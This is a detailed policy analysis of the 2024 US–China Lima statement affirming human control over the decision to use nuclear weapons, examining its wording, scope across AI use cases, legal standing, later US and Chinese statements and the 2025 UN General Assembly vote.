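# The 2024 US–China statement on human control over nuclear weapons use: what it covers and how it could be verified

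## How the pledge came about and the terms needed to judge it

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, where both were attending the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third and last meeting as presidents, since Biden had two months left in office. Xi hosted it at his hotel, and it lasted about 90 minutes, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Much of the agenda was familiar, including fentanyl, Taiwan, export controls and the war in Ukraine, but the two men also made a new statement affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

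That sentence, the Lima statement, became public through readouts, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting between leaders. The White House (2024) placed it in a paragraph on artificial intelligence, and Beijing published its own account. At a briefing the same day, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He called it an agreement. Brookings, the Washington research institute, is more cautious and describes a mutual declaration that "did not amount to a formal agreement". That caution is justified because nobody signed anything, and the sentence comes with no definitions and no means of checking.

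### Nuclear command, and what AI means inside it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry that decision out. In a simplified case, a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch and radars pick up the missile in flight. Officers use computers to help judge whether the signals are real and where the missile is heading. Advisers then brief the national leader. If the leader decides to use nuclear weapons, a coded order travels over protected links to crews in silos, submarines or aircraft, who check that it is authentic before they act.

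In the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Who decides in China is less certain, because most of what outsiders know comes from secondary sources. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, draws on one such source to place nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. In a nuclear campaign, the commission would most likely send orders straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional operations.

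"AI" is a loose term in this setting. The simplest kind is rule-based automation, in which engineers write fixed instructions for a program to follow, such as raising an alarm when radar returns cross a set threshold. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to a large set of examples until it can sort new cases, such as telling the heat of a rocket motor from sunlight on clouds, without anyone writing down the rule it uses. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are machine-learning systems trained on text. They could summarise intelligence reports for a leader's advisers or draft a list of options.

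Whether a system counts as AI does not determine whether it removes human control. A launch sequence on a simple timer would remove it as surely as a neural network would, while a sophisticated model that schedules aircraft maintenance would not affect it. Saalman finds AI, or signs of it, in missile guidance, early warning, equipment diagnostics and the management of warhead stockpiles. Most of these functions are not closely connected to the decision Biden and Xi spoke about, which is whether to use nuclear weapons, but some, especially early warning, influence what the person making that decision believes.

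### Verification and confidence-building

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. For example, New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed inspectors from each side to visit the other's bases and compare what they saw with what the other side had declared. A confidence-building measure is a much less demanding, voluntary step that increases transparency or improves communication without limiting or verifying anyone's capabilities.

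The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of American nuclear policy, gives an example close to the present case. It lists as a confidence-building measure the U.S. practice of keeping strategic missiles aimed at the open ocean day to day, so that an accidental launch would hit water. This may well be true, and would be reassuring if so, but Russia and China cannot confirm it by satellite because the target is a setting in a guidance computer, which American crews can change.

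Governments distinguish arms control from confidence-building and risk reduction. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, separates formal treaties that are "reciprocal and verifiable" from "less formal" measures of confidence-building and risk reduction. Sullivan made much the same distinction in Lima when a reporter asked whether the new sentence had to do with arms control. He answered that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He classed the Lima statement as risk reduction. By these definitions, the statement is at most a confidence-building measure, and neither government has agreed to supply the compliance data that would be expected under an arms control commitment.

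### From a Chinese position paper to Lima

China had written about human control of military AI three years earlier, in a position paper submitted on 13 December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, told the state news agency Xinhua (2021) that this was the country's first proposal for regulating the military uses of AI. The paper's central demand is that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", with efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, 2021).

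The ministry did not say which systems are relevant. The paper never uses the word "nuclear", and its venue was a conference on conventional arms. Beijing also tends to define autonomous weapons narrowly. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), it counts only systems that operate with no human oversight and that nobody can shut off once they are running, a test very few real weapons would meet. Still, the 2021 text called for military AI to develop "in a prudent and responsible manner", and those words recur in the American readout from Lima, in the sentence directly after the one on nuclear weapons.

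The American position started with nuclear weapons and is more specific. In the working paper of July 2022, written for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over the actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. They called this long-standing policy. The Nuclear Posture Review, which the Pentagon published that October, made the same commitment for the United States, promising always to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a system cannot complete a given action until a person acts. Both texts cover the steps before and after the decision as well as the decision itself.

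Washington then tried to turn its policy into an international norm, with little success. In February 2023 the State Department put the pledge into a draft political declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join. By November the passage was gone. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, explained that many governments had welcomed it, but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. The department did not want it to become an obstacle. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that China, which never joined the declaration, was evidently not the only country with doubts.

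That same month, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. The *South China Morning Post* had predicted a joint pledge to ban AI from the control of nuclear warheads, and American analysts thought it an obvious choice. One former official told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". The two presidents made no such pledge. They agreed only that their experts would talk about AI risks, and Sullivan was to continue the nuclear talks with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. The analysis in Lawfare offers some reasons for the failure. The two governments had hardly ever discussed military AI directly. The United States had already made the commitment on its own, so it had nothing to give up in exchange. And people tend to value an offer less when it comes from a rival, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. These are an outsider's guesses about Chinese motives,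 though the second identifies a real weakness in the American bargaining position.

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly in an online briefing that the United States would welcome a matching statement from China and Russia, as The Edge Malaysia reported. Twelve days later American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI, in Geneva. The White House (2024) listed no defence ministry among the participants. The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and the Chinese officials came from the foreign and science ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

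Neither government's account of the Geneva talks mentions nuclear weapons. The Americans raised what they saw as Chinese misuse of AI. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the Chinese made clear their "solemn position" on American restrictions against their AI sector. Saalman nonetheless traces the Lima statement to these talks. They may have provided the political opening, but the wording more probably came from the channel between Sullivan and Wang, given who was in the room in Geneva and what they reported. A week after the talks, Manoj Harjani suggested in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that human control over nuclear weapons could be the next subject.

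The next public test was the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which South Korea hosted on 9 and 10 September 2024. This series of intergovernmental meetings had begun in The Hague the year before. The summit produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Its fifth paragraph, reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, repeats the formula of the American, British and French working paper almost word for word. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) counted 96 countries present and 61 that signed. China sent a delegation but did not sign. The organisers had not invited Russia.

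Beijing gave no reason for its refusal. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied to questions by pointing to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Fox News (2024). The refusal does not show that China rejects human control over nuclear weapons, since the Blueprint covered much else, including risk assessments and confidence-building measures for military AI in general. The sources disagree on whether China's position had changed. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* and Fox News both report that China endorsed the vaguer "call to action" at The Hague in 2023, whereas Saalman writes that it endorsed neither text. If the news reports are right, something added in Seoul led Beijing to refuse, and the nuclear paragraph was one of the additions.

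Xi may have agreed to the Lima statement because of its forum, its scope, or both. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China was intent on counterbalancing American efforts to set standards for military AI, and agreeing on a sentence directly with Biden does not look like signing up to a Western project. The statement is also narrower than the Blueprint, since it mentions only the nuclear decision and not the actions that inform and execute it. Nothing Beijing said publicly at the time shows which explanation is correct.

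Meanwhile, on 24 October 2024, Biden tightened US rules by issuing a national security memorandum on AI and a framework telling agencies how to apply it. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) explains that the framework prohibits using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Agencies can seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this one. When Biden met Xi in Lima three weeks later, he affirmed something narrower than what he had already ordered his own government to do, so the new element was China's assent.

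### Why start there

When reporters at the briefing asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". "You need to start somewhere", he said, and human control over the decision was a straightforward proposition to start with. He would not predict further steps. Asked whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and there was one now.

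He has since filled in some of them himself. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that Chinese officials are habitually sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington meant diverging somewhat from Moscow. He writes that the sentence took "more than a year" to negotiate, but in an interview a month later, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he says "nearly a year". The difference matters little, since Lima came a year and a day after Woodside. But this is one negotiator's account, and he has an interest in the result looking hard-won.

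His answer about imminence makes the pledge harder to assess. If neither government was about to give a machine authority over a launch, the two countries would look the same from outside with or without the pledge, so the fact that neither has visibly done so since is very weak evidence that it is working. Judging the Lima statement therefore means establishing exactly what the two governments promised, whether the promise still holds, and how anyone outside their command systems could know.

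## Reading the text: what the two governments said and what they left out

The two governments published three official accounts of the Lima statement in English: the White House readout and two accounts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, both published on 17 November 2024. The ministry's own readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 08:28, and its spokesperson's follow-up, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 12:04. All three accounts include the nuclear sentence. The surrounding wording varies, but the thirteen words from "the need" to "nuclear weapons" are identical, so negotiators had almost certainly settled them in advance.

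| | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes ("affirmed") | Yes ("stressed") | Yes ("affirmed") |
| Dealing with the risks of AI and making it safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The missing line on military AI matters more than the change of verb. It is the only part of the paragraph that applies to military software outside the decision to use nuclear weapons, so without it the 08:28 readout contains nothing that covers early warning or targeting. The spokesperson restored the line three and a half hours later, in a list of "common understandings". The American version calls for developing the technology in a prudent and responsible "manner", and the Chinese version calls for a prudent and responsible "attitude" when developing it.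 Neither mentions deployment, so neither would give a government much basis for objecting to warning software already in service.

The ministry did not explain the omission. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the nuclear line came in the last sentence of the readout's main body and suggested that this might reflect the Chinese reluctance reported before the summit. The placement is weak evidence, because AI was the last of the shared topics and the ministry kept the same order in the overview, where it restored everything it had left out. Officials trying to play down the nuclear line would probably not have repeated it the same day.

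### The Chinese wording

The Chinese text of the readout, which the state news agency Xinhua circulated under the names of its reporters Han and Yang, is looser than the English. A single long sentence covers the dialogue on AI governance, the United Nations resolutions and the need for international cooperation, and ends with the clause on nuclear weapons, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. It has no word for "stressed". The phrase for "the need" belongs to the part about cooperation, and the nuclear clause has only 应, "should".

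The Chinese clause can be read in two ways. The more natural reading matches the English, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The grammar also permits "should maintain the decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons". On that reading, each government maintains a policy that people control the use itself, which could include the steps after an order as well as the order. The first reading is much stronger, because the ministry twice translated the readout's formula that way on the same morning and the presidents had no earlier joint decision to maintain. Still, anyone who wants to make the sentence more precise will have to revise the Chinese as well as the English.

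### The sentence, word by word

Affirming a need means agreeing that something ought to happen, which is less than promising to do it. On a narrow reading, the two presidents shared an opinion, and a government that automated its launch decision would be contradicting itself. On a broader reading, they made a promise, because each was in charge of the thing he called necessary, and automating the decision would break that promise. Sullivan leaned towards the broader reading. According to the White House (2024) transcript of his briefing, he told reporters that the readout would have the sentence "stated as an agreement", but the readout's verb is "affirmed". The Chinese ministry wrote that the presidents "agreed" to keep up communication and to coordinate macroeconomic policy, but it did not use that stronger verb for nuclear weapons.

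"Maintain" implies that human control already exists in both countries, but neither government described its existing arrangements, so there is no baseline. On the weakest reading, each government must only avoid giving a machine a decision that people now make, and a government whose human control was already weak in November 2024 could leave it that way. "Maintain" could also mean keeping people in control as the technology changes, which would require testing new software, training staff to question it, and perhaps refusing some systems altogether. Sullivan saw no imminent danger of a handover to AI, and if he was right, neither government had to change anything to satisfy the weakest reading.

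The phrase "human control" does not specify which human. Read literally, it covers a submarine captain who launches without orders as well as Biden or Xi. The official sentence also doesn't mention AI, which appears only in the surrounding paragraph. This omission is useful because the sentence then applies to simple automation too. In *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English report on the Chinese government's website, Xinhua added the contrast, writing "human control, instead of AI". Both sides probably had this contrast in mind, but it narrows the text, because an engineer could argue that a fixed set of rules is not AI.

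How much control the human needs is harder to settle. It might be enough that a person gives the order. Or the person might also need to be able to judge the situation and refuse. By that standard, a leader who approved a machine's recommendation within minutes, without seeing any of the underlying data, would not be in control. The Lima text provides no practical test for distinguishing the two.

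"Control" is a stronger word than "involvement", since an officer who passes on a computer's instruction is involved in the decision without controlling it. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a new understanding between Donald Trump and Xi under which humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action, since it would keep AI from acting autonomously in any "major military actions", but his reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons.

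The phrase "the decision" limits the sentence more than any other. Read narrowly, it means the moment when a leader approves a strike. Read broadly, it means the process in which officers assess a warning, staff prepare options, and the leader chooses whether to strike, with what and against which targets. Most of the work that AI might plausibly do is in that broader process, and very little is in the moment of approval. Commentators often overlook this limit. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) that the presidents had agreed humans must keep control "over nuclear weapons". That would be a much larger commitment, because humans would also have to control a weapon's guidance, locks and launch equipment.

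China's submission to the United Nations under General Assembly resolution 79/239 does refer to weapons. It calls for people to control the "relevant weapon systems" and for humans always to bear final responsibility. The word "relevant" is as vague as it was in the 2021 position paper, but weapon systems are physical equipment, which an inspector can at least in principle examine. An inspector can't observe a person's decision, but could check whether the equipment needs that decision before it acts.

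In its ordinary sense, "to use" a nuclear weapon means to fire it. Strategists also talk of using nuclear forces to threaten or deter, and a broad reading could include the steps that make a threat credible, such as raising alert levels or sending mobile launchers out of their bases. Under the ordinary reading, the Lima statement would not cover software that automatically raised one country's alert level whenever satellites detected unusual activity in the other, even though the other country might well conclude that an attack was coming.

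### What the 2022 American wording adds

Two years before the Lima statement, the United States had made a written commitment that covers much of the same subject. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the main texts. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to initiate and terminate the use of nuclear weapons. A working paper it had submitted with Britain and France that summer applied almost the same wording to "sovereign decisions" and promised "human control and involvement".

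The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It omits the American text's word "informing", so nothing in it expressly requires a person to check the warning, the intelligence or the list of options that reach the leader. It also omits "executing", and so does not expressly require a person to send the order, confirm that it is authentic or fire the weapons. Nor does it cover a leader's decision to stop, which may come after the first exchange. The American text requires human involvement in making that decision and carrying it out.

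The longer formula also has weaknesses. "Critical" is undefined, so a government could exempt a program that merges radar and satellite data by calling it a convenience. The Pentagon adopted a definition of "in the loop" in 2012, but it concerns weapons that need a human operator to select targets and authorise an attack on them. That definition is hard to apply to software that writes a briefing. It is unclear, for example, whether an analyst who reads the draft and passes it on is in the loop. The posture review also covers only the president's decisions, so it applies only to the United States.

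In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This protects human control over the steps after the decision, whereas the Lima statement protects human control over the decision itself, so the two hardly overlap.

The short formula has an American precedent. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The recommendation is close in scope to the Lima statement and also uses the verb "affirm", so American negotiators may have planned a short text from the start. The text could also be what remained after Beijing removed the parts it disliked. China had declined to sign the longer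 formula in Seoul two months earlier, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported at the time. Without the drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell which explanation is right.

### Seven cases

The table below shows how much the difference matters in concrete cases. "Covered" means that the text requires a human at that point, not that it bans the software. The markings are based only on the most natural reading of each text, regardless of how close each system is to existing practice.

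| Use of AI | Lima statement | 2022 US wording |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that launches by itself | Covered | Covered |
| An automatic retaliation system that a leader switches on in advance | Unclear | Covered |
| Warning assessments written by AI | Not covered | Covered |
| Strike options ranked by AI | Unclear | Covered |
| AI targeting after a leader has authorised a strike | Not covered | Covered |
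| Nuclear-capable craft piloted by AI | Not covered | Unclear |
| AI attacks on the rival's command network | Not covered | Not covered |

The Lima statement settles only one case, that of an AI that chooses to launch nuclear weapons on its own. According to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow but have not yet renounced it in a formal commitment.

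The retaliation system is a harder case. A leader might activate it in a crisis, with orders to fire if it detects nuclear explosions on home soil and loses contact with the capital. A defender of the system would argue that the leader made the decision when activating it, and merely attached conditions. A critic would reply that the system decides, because it alone judges whether those conditions have been met, possibly after everyone who could have cancelled the order is dead. The Lima text does not specify when "the decision" takes place, so it supports either side. The critic has the better case in substance, because a conditional order leaves the machine to judge whether an attack has really happened, which is the most error-prone judgement. The American wording makes the argument easier to settle, because no human would take part in executing the launch.

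The Lima statement does not cover warning assessments, because they inform a decision without being one. "Human control" could be stretched to include them, since a leader whose only picture of an attack comes from a program has limited control. The Seoul text counts against that reading, because both governments had seen its wording, which included "informing", and the statement they adopted in Lima left the word out. The exception would be a military plan under which a confirmed warning leads to a launch with no further choice by anyone, since the assessment would then be the decision.

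Ranked strike options are closer to the limit of what the statement covers, since choosing among them is part of deciding how to use the weapons. If a program picks three plans out of twenty and the leader sees only those, the program has already made part of the decision. Its part is much smaller if the leader's advisers can call up the other seventeen and have time to do so. The software could be identical in both cases, so ranked options have to be marked "unclear".

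The Lima statement covers little that happens after a leader has authorised a strike. Software might then shift a warhead to a new aim point because another missile has failed or a mobile launcher has moved, but the leader would already have decided to use nuclear weapons. That decision presumably does not cover every change of target. If the software chose a city that the leader had ruled out, it would be fair to call this a new use that no human had decided on, but the statement does not define where execution ends and a new decision begins.

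Piloting is also separate from the decision to use nuclear weapons. An uncrewed submarine could navigate by itself for months and still wait for a human order before firing, as a crewed one does. It is unclear whether the American wording covers piloting, because steering a craft to its launch point during an attack may be an action "critical to executing" the order, while an ordinary patrol probably is not.

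Neither text covers the case in the last row, an AI-assisted attack on the other side's command network. Such an attack could cut a leader off from the forces or feed false data into the warning system, and it might damage human control more than anything the attacker installed in its own systems. "Maintain" most naturally refers to a government's control over its own weapons. But the Lima wording leaves slightly more room for a broader reading than the American one, because it does not specify whose decision must stay under human control. Beijing or Washington could therefore argue that each had accepted a reason not to destroy the other's control. That argument is a stretch, and neither government seems likely to make it.

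The line on prudent military AI covers most of the cases that the nuclear sentence misses, but in it the two governments call only for careful thought during development. Little outside these texts fills the gaps. SIPRI (2025), the peace research institute in Stockholm, found no dedicated governance framework for AI in nuclear systems and noted that existing initiatives had mostly concentrated on human control over nuclear decision-making.

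### Legal standing

The Lima statement is a political statement. It has no signatures, definitions, duration, withdrawal clause or body to hear complaints. Within a week, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that it was not binding and that nothing guaranteed a formal agreement would follow.

An unsigned statement can still be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its president's and ministers' public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though France had signed no agreement to that effect with the countries that sued it. The court based this on whether the speakers had meant to accept an obligation, and added that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted restrictively. The Lima statement would be weak on both points. Biden and Xi affirmed a need, whereas French officials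 had announced what France was going to do, and a restrictive interpretation would favour the narrow reading of every phrase discussed above.

New START had a ten-year term, which the United States and Russia later extended by five years. It required three months' notice of withdrawal and set up a commission where their officials could raise questions about compliance. The Lima statement has none of these provisions, so either government could abandon it without notice. If one suspected the other of automating too much, it could complain through ordinary diplomatic channels, but it would have no agreed definition to point to. The other could answer that a human still makes the decision, and on the narrow reading this might be true.

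A single joint text would have avoided some of the difficulty, because readers would not have to compare versions to see which sentences each one left out. Xi, Vladimir Putin and Trump issued a joint text in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its nuclear clause repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and adds that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. It is no more precise than the Lima statement and does not mention AI or human control.

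The statement sets no duration. A political statement depends much more than a treaty does on whether the next leader chooses to take it up, because a treaty still binds a state when its government changes. On the day of the Lima meeting, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he replied, and said that the new administration would make its own decisions.

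## Checking whether the pledge is still in force

Outsiders can check whether the two governments still accept the Lima statement, though strictly it was never "in force", because that term applies to treaties. Xi affirmed the statement himself and is still in office, but Biden has left, so most of the doubt is about whether the US still accepts it.

A government's later actions can help show whether its pledge is still in force. It may repudiate the pledge, which would settle the matter. It may repeat the pledge, which counts for more when a new leader does so in a prepared text and in the same words. It may weaken the pledge by restating it in similar words that cover less. Or it may write the content into domestic rules, which then apply to officials who had no part in the original promise. Silence shows very little, since new presidents seldom confirm their predecessors' statements one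 by one.

By these tests, the pledge is still in force, at least formally. Neither government appears to have disowned it, and the Trump administration has repeated an American commitment that goes well beyond it. But accounts of what Trump and Xi have since agreed about human control concern AI in general, and that wording protects human control over nuclear weapons use less well than the Lima sentence does.

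### The American statute

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 became law in December 2024, a few weeks after the Lima meeting. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text under the title *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*. The section has two parts. In the first, Congress gives its opinion that AI could make early warning and communication networks more secure, improve military planning and help model how ageing warheads behave, but that "particular care" is necessary so that these tools do not expose the arsenal to compromise.

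In the second part, Congress set out a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It named three areas where AI might do so: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the forces carry out a president's decision.

"Positive" means that someone has to do something, such as turn a key or enter a code, before the weapon fires. A system that launched unless an officer cancelled the launch in time would not meet this requirement, because failing to object is not an action. The Lima sentence does not make clear whether such a system is allowed.

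Section 1638 has modest legal force. Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards, but it did not ban any system, withhold any money, or require the Pentagon to report or certify anything. A court would be unlikely to enforce such a statement, though a congressional committee could cite it when questioning an official. The framework that Biden issued in October 2024 is much firmer, since it prohibits agencies from using AI to remove the human from the critical steps. But section 1638 is harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal it, while a president can rewrite the framework alone.

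Section 1638 has no end date, but Congress passes a new defence authorisation act almost every year and may use it to amend old provisions. Anyone relying on the 2024 wording should first check the acts for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 for changes.

The section also should not be read as the American implementation of the Lima statement, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) presented the section's requirement for human action as a policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on. The section mentions neither China nor the meeting, and it concerns the execution of a decision, which the Lima sentence leaves out. Work on the section probably began before the meeting. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the campaign group Encode, describes "extensive engagement" with the armed services committees over the provision,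 and the three or four weeks after the meeting would have left little time for that.

Encode also claims more for the measure than its wording supports. It says the measure keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control" and calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command. The measure may be the first such policy in statute, but the Pentagon published its own commitment in 2022.

### What the Trump administration has repeated

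The best evidence of the current American position is a statement that a French diplomat made on 31 October 2025 to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, on behalf of France, Britain and the United States. According to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three countries reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear weapon employment.

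The joint statement France delivered repeats the formula from its sponsors' 2022 working paper almost word for word, and by then Trump had been president for nine months. The formula is broader than the Lima sentence because it also covers the steps before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that three days later the American delegate referred the committee to the joint statement for a fuller account of US positions, so it is hard to argue that France spoke without US approval.

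The Trump administration has restated the substance of the commitment, so the commitment no longer depends on the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which any later administration can replace. However, the joint statement may omit one detail from the review, which expressly covered a president's decision to terminate nuclear use as well as to initiate it. The statement refers only to decisions "concerning" employment, which probably includes stopping, but a reader has to infer that.

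The text is less satisfactory as a renewal of the Lima statement. It mentions neither Biden nor Xi, and the three governments addressed it to the whole committee. The same speech criticises an unnamed nuclear-weapon state for a "significant and opaque build-up", and the American delegate's remarks on 3 November make clear that this meant China. The administration reaffirmed a promise the United States had already made on its own. The speech does not show whether the administration also believes it has a shared understanding with Beijing.

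### The General Assembly vote

The three governments were explaining why they had just voted against a resolution on human control of nuclear command. The vote is easy to misread as a contradiction.

Mexico began consultations on the draft resolution in July 2025. When it presented the draft on 30 October, it assured the committee that there would be no new mechanism or process and no cost to the budget (transcript in United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The committee approved the draft on 31 October, according to the official UN record, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the date as 6 November. The full General Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions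 of Its First Committee*).

The text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding. The Assembly demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. This is far broader than the Lima statement because it covers the whole system, including sensors and communication links, rather than only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urges any nuclear-weapon state without a published policy to adopt one. The policy would affirm that humans will keep control of these systems and that no such system will start a decision on nuclear use by itself, and would explain how the state will put this into practice.

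Meeting that request requires more from China than from the United States. The United States can cite its 2022 review and section 1638, although neither contains much about practice. China's general statements on military AI do not specifically address nuclear command.

The preamble quotes the Lima sentence and urges other states to make "similar explicit declarations". Delegations could demand separate votes on individual paragraphs, and the official record lists two such votes, on a paragraph about the technical failings of AI and on another about returning to the subject in 2026. The United States voted against both paragraphs and China abstained on both. No delegation demanded a vote on the Lima paragraph, though this would have been a convenient way for either government to distance itself from the pledge. This is weak evidence that both still stand by it, since states have many reasons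 for leaving a paragraph unchallenged.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Israel and North Korea opposed the resolution, and the others gave or reportedly gave these reasons:

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text says too little about AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
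| China | Abstained | Reportedly similar to those of other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | Key concepts need more discussion, and AI might improve nuclear command |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside command systems and ignores differences in national practice |

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) is the source for the reasons given for Russia, China and Pakistan. India's delegate said in the same speech that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. At least four of the states that withheld their support therefore endorsed human control over nuclear use while doing so, which makes a vote on this resolution a poor measure of a government's view of that principle.

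The American complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions that AI could help verify disarmament, but not that it could make warning or communications more reliable. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also told the committee that the text could have done more to highlight how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. But this omission is a weak reason to oppose a non-binding text whose central demand the United States says it already meets.

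US hostility to the UN as a forum probably mattered more. In the same session, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, though it had supported a similar text in 2024. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, quote the American explanation, in which the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control" over the technology and called UN decisions on the future of AI a gross violation of sovereignty. They also list several resolutions on other subjects, including one on an arms race in outer space, that the committee adopted by consensus until the United States called for a vote and opposed them. Klare connects the vote on nuclear command to the same outlook. If that is right, the United States was objecting to UN rules on AI, and that objection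 does not apply to a bilateral statement like the one made in Lima.

China's position is harder to interpret. Mennesson and Harjani write only that its reasoning was "similar to that of the other" nuclear-weapon states. But Russia objected to the timing and forum, while the three Western powers objected to the balance of the text, so "similar" could refer to either. An abstention would make sense if China had qualms about the wording but did not want to vote against a document that quotes its own president with approval. This is a guess, and China's own explanation of vote would be better evidence than any paraphrase of it.

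The Assembly also placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. This allows a debate and a new resolution but guarantees neither. Even some supporters were unsure what should come next. Switzerland, for example, complained that the text did not set out the follow-up in concrete terms. The United States has asked sponsors to bring their annual nuclear resolutions only every second or third year. If there is a second resolution, the most informative change would be a yes vote from China or the United States, or an explanation from either that refers to Lima by name.

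### China's own wording

Beijing publishes little about how it runs its nuclear forces, so outsiders have to rely mostly on general statements. Its arms control white paper of November 2025, published a year after the Lima statement, calls for keeping "relevant weapons systems" under human control but does not name nuclear weapons in that connection. A reader might have expected the white paper to repeat the Lima pledge.

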